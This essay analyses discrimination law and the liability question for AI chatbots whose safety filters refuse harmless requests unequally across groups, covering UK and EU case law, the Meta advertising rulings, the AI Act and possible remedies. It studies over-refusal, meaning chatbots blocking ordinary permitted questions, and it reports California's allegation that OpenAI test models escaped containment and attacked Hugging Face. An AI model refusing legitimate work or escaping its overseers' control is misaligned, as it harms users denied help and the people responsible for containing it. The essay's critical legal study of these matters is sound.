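Suppose a woman in Leeds has missed two contraceptive pills and asks a chatbot what to do. A filter meant to block pornography refuses her question. British and EU courts would use nearly the same test to decide whether this is indirect discrimination.

She first has to identify a neutral practice that applies to everyone. Blocking every request that the classifier rates as sexual would qualify. A single random refusal might not, because the Court of Appeal held in *Ishola v Transport for London* (2020) that a one-off act is not a practice unless it would happen again in a similar case. Sending the question several times and keeping the replies would help her show whether the refusal recurs.

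The next step is to choose whom to compare, which decides whether an exposure gap counts at all. Suppose that in one month 6% of women and 2% of men ask the chatbot about contraception, and the filter blocks 90% of them. It then refuses 5.4% of all women and 1.8% of all men, a threefold difference, but among people who ask, it refuses the same share of each sex.

*Essop v Home Office* (2017) supports using the wider group for comparison. Home Office staff had to pass a test to be promoted, and ethnic minority and older candidates failed more often for reasons nobody could identify. The UK Supreme Court compared everyone who took the test, including those who passed. By analogy, the right group for a filter is everyone whose requests it checks, not only those who ask about the blocked topic. A developer would answer that the filter does not affect people who never ask about contraception in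 any useful sense. No court has yet had to choose between the two groups.

The woman must also show a particular disadvantage to women and to herself. In *Essop*, the court held that claimants need not explain why a practice disadvantages their group, and that the reason may lie outside the defendant's control. American appeals courts disagree on this point. In Britain, the developer cannot defend itself by saying that it did not decide who needs contraception. It could say that the same advice is on the National Health Service's website, which makes the disadvantage smaller, but she has still lost a service that other users get.

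The developer then has to justify the rule. Keeping pornography away from children is clearly a legitimate aim, while saving money would not be enough on its own. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a ride-hailing company whose face recognition makes more mistakes with some groups. The company might argue that no other method would keep passengers safe.

Finally, the rule must be *proportionate*, meaning that it helps to achieve its aim, goes no further than necessary and does not disadvantage users more than the aim justifies. Refusing advice about missed pills does nothing to stop pornography, so the developer would have to show that it can't separate the two. Suppose its present filter blocks 99% of requests for pornography and 90% of questions about contraception, while a filter that recognises medical questions would block 98% and 5%. Switching would let through twice as many pornographic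 requests, but a court would probably still think the present filter excessive. If the requests were for help with a biological weapon instead of pornography, preventing that doubling could easily justify the present filter.

At this last step, British and EU law require the defendant to show that its rule is necessary, so the developer, not the user, would have to test narrower filters. American law instead requires the claimant to point to a less discriminatory alternative. A user who wins in Britain may not receive much money, because when indirect discrimination was unintended, the court must consider other remedies before it awards damages.

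In Britain, the Act also requires service providers to anticipate disabled customers' needs and make reasonable adjustments, and it treats HIV as a disability from diagnosis. Someone with HIV could argue that a developer with a virology filter should give patients a way to get answers about their own treatment. What counts as reasonable would depend on how easily an attacker could pose as a patient.

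### Electricity meters out of reach

A claimant only has to establish facts from which a court could infer discrimination. The defendant must then disprove it. Statistics can supply those facts, and so can a visible pattern, as in *CHEZ* (2015).

CHEZ supplied electricity to the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. It normally mounted meters 1.7 metres above the ground, but in a mostly Roma district it mounted them at six or seven metres to stop tampering. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop there, could not read her meter to check her bills.

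The EU's Court of Justice left the final decision to a Bulgarian court but identified facts that could support an inference of direct discrimination. CHEZ had said that Roma people did most of the tampering. It offered no proof of the tampering, arguing that it was common knowledge. It had also kept every household's meter out of reach for many years, whether or not anyone in the household had tampered with it. Unless CHEZ could show that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity, it would lose without any chance to justify the practice.

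The court also considered what would follow if the practice was neutral. Preventing theft was a legitimate aim, but the Bulgarian court had to check whether other methods would work, since other electricity companies had reportedly stopped placing meters high up. Even if nothing else worked, the practice seemed excessive, because it stigmatised the whole district and stopped honest customers from checking how much electricity they used.

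This reasoning is a serious problem for a region filter, which likewise puts everyone from a place under suspicion because of what some people there have done. The developer would need better evidence than a belief that misuse comes from that region. The nurse's claim is different because nobody has singled out Nigerians, so she would have to rely on her audit's sevenfold gap to raise an inference of indirect discrimination. The court has also held that claimants have no automatic right to a defendant's records, but judges may take a refusal to disclose them into account, so a developer would run a risk by keeping its refusal data secret.

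Nikolova was not Roma, but the court held that she could still sue because the practice put her at the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. Britain wrote this rule into section 19A of the Equality Act, in force since January 2024. A white English colleague of the nurse who treats the same patients and gets the same refusals may also be able to sue, if the filter particularly disadvantages people of Nigerian origin and the developer can't justify it. In principle, the rule lets many more people sue over exposure gaps, though nobody has tested it on a filter.

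### Facebook's job advertisements

The closest European decisions on an algorithm's unintended effects concern who saw job advertisements on Facebook. The campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements and let Facebook choose the audience. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men made up 90.9% of the people who saw advertisements for jobs such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw advertisements for jobs such as preschool teacher.

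On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, which owns Facebook, had indirectly discriminated by sex. Prakken d'Oliveira, the claimants' law firm, reports in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination* that the institute treated showing people job advertisements as a service. According to the firm, the institute held that the tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had failed to rebut, and that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that Meta had acknowledged its algorithm could use data on users' gender.

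France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. In campaign groups' tests on Facebook, women made up 94% of the audience for a childcare job and men made up 85% of the audience for a pilot's job. If equal numbers of men and women use Facebook, a woman was about 16 times as likely as a man to see the childcare job. The Défenseur des droits found a presumption of indirect discrimination against both sexes, because men were less likely to see the childcare job and women were less likely to see the pilot's job. It gave the platform three months to make its job advertisements non-discriminatory. Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

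Neither decision binds Meta. The French body can issue a formal demand and then a public report, but it cannot fine anyone. The decisions still help someone challenging a chatbot, because both bodies accepted tests from outside the company and did not require proof of how the algorithm worked or what Meta intended. They apply more closely to a sensitivity gap than to an exposure gap, since Facebook was showing different things to different users. The Dutch duty to monitor would matter most if courts extended it to chatbots, because developers would then have to measure refusals by group.

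An earlier decision by the same Dutch institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, concerns a product that people use for themselves. The company behind the dating app Breeze had asked the institute about its own algorithm, because the app seemed to show users with darker skin or foreign origins less often. The algorithm had learned from other users' choices, and in September 2023 the institute held that Breeze was not only allowed but required to correct it. The institute also tells employers that they are responsible when an algorithm discriminates by accident.

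That principle may also catch companies that build products on someone else's model. In 2025 the French body considered a letting agency that had turned down a disabled woman even though her income was sufficient. The agency's rent insurance policy counted disability pensions only as supplementary income, so people who lived on one could never qualify. The body found that the agency had committed direct discrimination and should have refused to apply the insurer's rule. A letting agency whose chatbot inherits an unlawful filter might likewise be unable to blame the model's developer.

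### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act mostly regulates how companies build and sell AI, and gives users no general right to an answer or to equal refusal rates.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed by 16 months the duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the transparency rules kept their original date, and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the start date for two new bans.

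| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | What it gives a refused user |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No individual right |
| Transparency, such as telling people they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | No notice of refusals or silent downgrades |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Nothing, and possibly more refusals |
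| Duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | Checks for bias if the refusal happens inside, for example, a hiring tool |

The duties for general-purpose models may help a developer defend its filters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice under the Act that requires them to assess four risks in their most capable models: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four. A developer could cite the code to show that a biology filter has a legitimate aim, but would still have to show that the filter was no broader than necessary.

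The new bans create a similar imbalance. They cover systems intended to produce such images and systems that foreseeably produce them without adequate safeguards. The regulation's introductory text lists refusal training and content filters among the possible safeguards. It excludes medical uses such as mammograms, and the bans don't require a chatbot to refuse written questions about sex. But a developer risks a fine under the Act for filtering too little and faces no matching penalty for also blocking breast-cancer images. The medical exclusion could help a patient argue that a broader filter was unnecessary.

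A less prominent amendment to the Act could make unequal refusals easier to find. Developers that wanted to compare refusal rates by ethnicity, religion or health faced strict limits on using such data. The Act originally relaxed these limits only for providers of high-risk systems, but the amended version also lets developers of other AI systems and models use the data where strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. This removes one excuse for not measuring refusals by group, but does not require developers of ordinary chatbots to do so.

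### What data protection law adds

Under the GDPR, users can ask a developer for the personal data it holds about them. The data should normally include any risk rating on their account, and might show whether a refusal came from an account penalty or from the question. Demands for erasure are less reliable, since they have led developers to block people's names.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing one question about contraception would rarely have such an effect, but closing an account might, especially if the person needs it for work. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeals court applied the article to Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated with little real human involvement. The recruiter who lost a ChatGPT account over candidates' résumés would therefore have a better claim than the nurse,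 if no person had properly reviewed the decision. Britain relaxed its version of the article in 2025, but people can still ask for human review of significant automated decisions.

Campaigners are also combining data protection with equality law. In a February brief, La Quadrature du Net (2026), a French digital rights group, challenged an algorithm used by France's family benefits agency. It argued that the system broke Article 22 and discriminated directly and indirectly, and it criticised the agency for defending the system's secrecy. The same combination could work against a region filter that scores each user and then restricts their account. It would do little against a filter that blocks a topic for everyone, which doesn't need to profile anyone.

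## Should developers be liable, and for what?

Existing law covers unequal refusals mainly when they cause someone to lose or be denied a job or a home, or when the person lives somewhere with a broad equality law. Lawmakers could go further, and the best case is for making developers liable if they fail to test their filters for unequal effects or reject a fairer filter that would be about as safe. Liability for every difference in refusal rates is harder to defend, because a developer may have no safe way to remove some differences.

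### What only the developer can see

A refusal doesn't show a user how the chatbot treats other people. The developer has the logs and can rerun a conversation with a different name or filter. Even a state may struggle to get such records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its testing of dangerous models, and the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a state with subpoena powers got so little, an ordinary user would probably get less.

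Silent downgrades are harder still to discover, because users don't know they have anything to complain about. Anthropic's hidden limit on AI research was one example, and OpenAI's unannounced rerouting was another. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company as saying it planned to add notices for users it was rerouting because of cybersecurity checks. OpenAI now promises to tell users when it switches models.

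A customer who meets a prejudiced bank clerk can try another clerk, but a chatbot applies the same classifier, with the same mistakes, to every user. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 2% of them ask one harmless question a month on a filtered topic, and the filter wrongly refuses a tenth of those questions. If each of the 200,000 false refusals wastes ten minutes, users lose about 33,000 hours a month. Ten minutes is too little for any one user to hire a lawyer over, so without group lawsuits or a regulator, the developer would never pay for the lost time.

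*Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, published by an American civil rights group, adds that the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to test before release. It also points to *discovery*, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. A claimant who starts with only evidence of unequal results may learn through discovery that the system used race directly, and can then sue for intentional discrimination.

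### Small losses and missing data

Opponents of liability can reply that a refused question does much less harm than a refused mortgage, because the user can search the web, ask another chatbot or reword the question. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) supports a duty for developers to look for fairer models, but would limit it to fields that civil rights law already covers, such as jobs and credit.

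The option of using a rival chatbot is a good reason not to award damages for one lost answer about giraffes. It is less convincing when the user doesn't know the answer was weaker, or when an employer chose the tool that contains the chatbot. Rival chatbots are also poor substitutes if they all block the same topics, as those from the largest developers tend to do in biology. A law could address this objection to liability by covering only repeated refusals, account closures and refusals with serious consequences.

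Developers can also say that they don't know their users' race, religion or health, and that collecting such data would threaten privacy. This is a fair defence for a developer that can't say exactly how unequal its refusals are, because measuring an exposure gap requires that data, and a survey of volunteers would give only a rough figure. It doesn't excuse a developer that has never checked whether its filter treats Mary and Fatima alike, because a paired test uses invented names and needs no data about users.

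### Lawsuits over answers the chatbot did give

Developers are rarely sued over a model's refusals, but they can be sued over its answers. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are seeking penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT and stronger protections for users.

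OpenAI says it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company already faced dozens of private suits, as well as suits by Florida and British Columbia. Some commentators, including Bhardwaj (2026) in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, want courts to go further.

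Lawsuits over harm to users can cost developers far more than discrimination cases. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over young people's use of social media. The lender Earnest paid $2.5 million in 2025 to settle claims by Massachusetts that its AI disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. Meta is a far larger company, but any developer's lawyers can see that lawsuits over harm to users are the greater risk.

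The new lawsuits also push developers to be more cautious in areas where refusals may already be unequal. Some models give patients less complete medical answers than doctors, and may refuse more often when a user mentions a mental health condition. A developer could refuse vulnerable people more often to show a judge that it treats them carefully.

California's suit concerns experimental OpenAI models that, the state says, escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards while testing its models and has lost control of its agents more than 80 times. OpenAI could address that complaint with better containment, but not by refusing patients' questions. Still, a company accused of weak safeguards has a reason not to announce that it is loosening any filter.

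Supporters of liability can use this pressure to argue for their side. Suppose one answer in a million to some kind of health question causes $1 million of harm, which the developer must pay for, while each refusal costs the user $5 in time and worry. On average, an answer then does $1 of harm and saves the user $5, so the chatbot should answer. But a developer that pays for bad answers and not for bad refusals saves an average of $1 each time it refuses. The risk of losing frustrated customers gives it some reason to answer, but not if those customers belong to a group too small to affect revenue.

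Adding a second kind of liability might not restore the balance, because a developer facing both kinds might stop covering health altogether. If the law demanded only equal refusal rates, a developer could also comply by refusing more people in the better-served group, which helps nobody. To prevent both outcomes, a court has to ask whether the developer could have better served the people it refused without endangering anyone else.

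### Was a fairer filter available?

Liability should depend mainly on whether a less discriminatory alternative existed. If a fairer filter would have been about as safe, the developer burdened people for little or no safety benefit. Otherwise, damages would punish the developer for a disparity it could remove only by helping attackers or withdrawing the product.

Research on lending and hiring suggests that less discriminatory alternatives are common. For most prediction problems, many models are about equally accurate but make their mistakes on different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* concludes that an equally accurate and less discriminatory model "almost always exists". In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tried a very simple search, retraining a model up to 100 times on random samples of the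 same data and keeping the version with the smallest gap between groups on separate data. On data none of the versions had seen, the search reduced the gap on average, with no loss of performance.

Firms might object that such a search could go on forever. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, even for a firm with complete information about the population, but that such a firm can efficiently find a model that is nearly as good. It would therefore not be impossible to comply with a law that required only a significant improvement.

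The same paper also discusses the trade-off between accuracy and equality. If one group repays loans more often than another, a perfectly accurate lender will approve that group more often. *False* refusals don't create this conflict, because a perfect filter wrongly refuses nobody. Improvements can narrow an exposure gap long before the filter is perfect. In the earlier worked example, halving the false refusal rate on the filtered topic for everyone would cut group A's overall rate from 2.08% to 1.08% and group B's from 0.30% to 0.20%. The difference between the groups would fall by about half without the filter using any information about group membership.

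Toxicity filters, at least, vary enough for a developer's choice among them to matter. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that leading models for detecting toxic language classified the same texts differently, even when human reviewers all agreed. These conflicts were more common for texts aimed at particular groups, such as posts attacking LGBTQ people. A developer that picks one of these models without checking how it handles such texts is accidentally deciding how those groups are treated.

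Weapons filters are a harder case than lending models. Borrowers don't usually study a bank's model to find its blind spots, but attackers do study filters, so two filters that score equally well on past requests may not be equally safe. A small loss in performance also does much more harm in a weapons filter. In a dispute over the lender Upstart, an independent monitor found changes to its model that would have reduced racial disparities. Upstart refused to make them because they would lower the model's accuracy, and the monitor replied that the drop was "so small as to not be meaningful". A lender can survive slightly more defaults, but a similar drop in a biology filter's accuracy might let through a request that helps someone make a weapon.

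Courts also need to guard against alternatives that look good only in hindsight. A claimant might present a filter that would have stopped all 50 known attacks and refused no patients, but that filter may have memorised those attacks and would then miss the next one. Laufer and colleagues therefore say that an alternative should count only if it can *reasonably be projected* to do as well on new cases, which scores on past data alone cannot establish.

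They also distinguish what a firm could know before release from what everyone knows later, but don't settle which a court should use. For filters, the distinction suggests that a court deciding on damages for past refusals should ask which filter looked best before release, since the developer could not have used later data. A court deciding whether to order a change should use everything known by then, including the logs.

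### Five ways to make a filter fairer

The evidence is strongest for narrower classifiers. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which Claude models screened biological sequences, some from toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to handle 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%. The difference on harmless sequences is far too large to be chance, but the difference on toxins could be. A model can therefore refuse far fewer harmless requests and still refuse most dangerous ones. The test doesn't show that the two models are equally safe, because the margins of error leave room for Opus to be noticeably worse on toxins, and refusing to screen a toxin is not the same as refusing to help make one.

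*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions at a fixed level of resistance to attack. Anthropic's August 2026 update is the best commercial example, but outsiders can't judge whether it was equally safe. Anthropic gave a figure for the drop in biology fallbacks, but on safety it said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. A court would need a figure for safety as much as the one for fallbacks.

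**Training on paired examples** addresses the sensitivity gap. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, by researchers then mostly at Meta, gives one reason ordinary training can widen differences between groups. Developers often train a chatbot with a *reward model*, a second AI system that scores its answers. The researchers found that their reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a man instead of a woman, or a white person instead of a Black person. A chatbot trained to get high scores from it therefore learned to answer different groups differently.

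The study's best remedy takes the chatbot's answers for a man, rewords them to refer to a woman, and scores them alongside its answers for a woman, all under the woman's prompt. If one set scores better, training narrows the gap. A small model trained this way became about as helpful as one trained normally, and AI judges found its answers more consistent across groups. The methods tested slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it. The study covered two sexes and two races, and it did not measure refusals or resistance to attack. The remedy also would not change a separate classifier or a blocklist.

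A refusal that depends only on who is asking is hard to defend on safety grounds, because the developer needs an unusual reason to say that an answer the model would give Mary is dangerous to give Fatima. *Dialect vs Demographics* identified 706 prompts that a model completed for some stated identities and not for others, although the text to complete was the same. Some of these differences could be random.

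**Visible refusals with reasons** reduce the harm of unequal refusal rates, because users know to look elsewhere and can collect evidence, but they don't make the rates more equal. Even a visible refusal can reveal little. According to OpenAI, one of its notices reads "This content can't be shown", while an older version names the subject, telling users that their conversations have "multiple flags for possible biological safety risk". Attackers can use reasons to probe a filter, as Anthropic argued when it defended its hidden limit. Naming the broad topic gives away little, because attackers already know what they asked about, though revealing which phrase triggered the block would give away much more.

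**Appeals** suit lasting restrictions better than refusals of single questions. OpenAI warns API customers in *Cybersecurity checks* that it may temporarily limit their access while it reviews suspicious activity, and that it may occasionally flag legitimate security work. A person who loses access for a week has time to appeal. In the example of 200,000 false refusals a month, if one user in ten appealed and each case took 15 minutes, the developer would need about 30 full-time reviewers, not counting those needed for appeals from people whose requests really were dangerous. Appeals also favour users with time, confidence and good English, so the remaining refusals could be distributed more unequally than before.

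**Different thresholds for different groups** would equalise refusal rates most directly, but they are the worst of the five. To bring group A's overall rate down to group B's in the worked example, the filter would have to refuse only 1.1% of group A's harmless requests on the topic, while still refusing 10% of group B's. An attacker could exploit this by posing as a member of group A. The different thresholds would also be disparate treatment of group B users who asked the same question. A developer can avoid most of these problems by using group data only in testing, to choose one filter for everyone.

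### Five rules and three users

The table shows how five possible rules would affect three users. A chatbot won't proofread David Nguyen's CV because a different David Nguyen once complained about the chatbot. A transgender man asks how soon he can swim after applying testosterone gel, and a filter meant for pornography blocks his question. A virologist in Lagos can't get help with vaccine research because her university has no trusted access.

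| Rule | David Nguyen | Transgender man | Virologist in Lagos | Cost to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for unequal outcomes | Almost no help | Strong help, if he can prove the gap | Help only through nationality or ethnicity | High for dangerous topics, low for health advice |
| Liability for failing to test | Help if the tests include names | Help in finding the problem | Little help | Almost none |
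| Duty to publish refusal rates by group | No help | Some help, if enough users volunteer data | Help if the figures cover countries | Low |
| Right to notice and appeal | Most help | Notice helps at once, an appeal too late | Help if reviewers can assess individuals | Moderate |
| Safe harbour for documented testing | Little help | Indirect help | Little help | Low, and less pressure to loosen filters |

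*Liability for unequal outcomes* would make a developer pay whenever a protected group had a significantly higher false refusal rate, and would allow it no defence. This suits the transgender man's case, because few other people need the advice he wants and giving it helps no attacker. But the developer could equalise the rates by also refusing men who use the gel for low testosterone. The virologist's job is not a protected characteristic, so she would have to show that the filter disadvantages Nigerians. If she did, the developer would have to weaken its virology filter or keep paying. David Nguyen would rarely benefit, because one blocked name hardly changes the average false refusal rate for Vietnamese users.

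Allowing a defence when no fairer filter of similar safety was available would remove most of the danger. The rule would then resemble ordinary disparate impact law, and much would depend on who had the burden of proof. The developer should bear it, because only the developer can test its filter against realistic attacks. It should have to show that it looked for alternatives and explain why it rejected them, as British and EU law already tend to require. A court could let an independent expert examine the tests in private, so that instructions for getting round the filter didn't become public.

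*Liability for failing to test* has a precedent in the Earnest settlement, in which Massachusetts faulted the lender for "failing to test its models for disparate impact". Earnest agreed to test them in future. Extending this liability to chatbots would barely reduce safety, because testing a filter doesn't change it. If the developer had been required to check how many people share a name before blocking it, it would have learned about David Nguyen's namesakes. The virologist would benefit less, because a paired test would probably show that the filter blocks everyone who asks about her subject.

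A duty to test does not oblige developers to act on the results. Upstart accepted its monitor's advice on how to test for disparities but declined to change its model. A developer could similarly document that its filter blocks transgender users and leave the filter unchanged. Developers should therefore also have a duty to adopt a fairer filter when tests reveal one that is about as safe.

*A duty to publish refusal rates by group* would help journalists, researchers and rival companies compare developers, but would help individual users less. False figures would carry their own legal risk, as OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards now do in California. The figures would have to count silent downgrades, or a developer could lower its refusal rate by giving poor answers instead. For small groups, the developer would have to rely on volunteers and leave out numbers that could identify someone.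 For the virologist, rates by country would be more useful than rates by ethnicity. Very detailed figures by topic might show attackers where a filter is weak, so the published categories should stay broad.

*A right to notice and appeal* would help David Nguyen the most. He would learn that his name caused the error, and a reviewer could let his CV through without revealing why the other man had complained. By contrast, landlords relied on scores from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, whose system gave rejected tenants no meaningful way to appeal. An honest notice would help the transgender man because he could look elsewhere before his swim. A ruling two weeks later would come too late for him, though it could help the next person if it changed the filter.

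An appeal would help the virologist only if the reviewer could consider her own record and not just her university's. Such checks are becoming more common, as with Anthropic's newer verification programme for life science professionals. They are also the riskiest kind of appeal, because a skilled attacker can forge credentials. A developer could limit the damage by granting access for one project at a time and monitoring how the applicant uses it.

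*A safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it meets set conditions. Here it would cover a developer that tests its filters, documents the results and adopts reasonable alternatives. Developers complain that they face lawsuits whichever way they err, and a safe harbour would address this by protecting those that could show they had weighed both kinds of error. It would also give developers a reason to look for disparities they might otherwise avoid finding, because without this protection their own records of a problem could be used against them in court.

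Developers could abuse the protection by choosing tests that make their filters look fair. Laufer and colleagues describe this risk, which other researchers call *D-hacking*, on both sides of a lawsuit. A firm can report a gap on the data where it happens to be smallest, and a claimant can pick the one alternative that looks better by luck. To limit selective reporting by filter developers, a regulator could write some of the test prompts itself and keep them secret. The protection should cover only damages for past refusals, so that a court could still order a change if logs showed that a filter did worse in use than in its tests.

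A safe harbour for false refusals would not protect OpenAI from the eight states' claims, which concern harmful answers. Lawmakers could extend it to a developer that narrowed a filter after careful testing and was then sued over a harmful answer that the old filter would have blocked. That would reduce the incentive to refuse too much. But it would leave an injured person with nobody to sue, so it would be easier to justify for information in ordinary medical leaflets than for virology, where one mistake could harm thousands of people who never used the chatbot.
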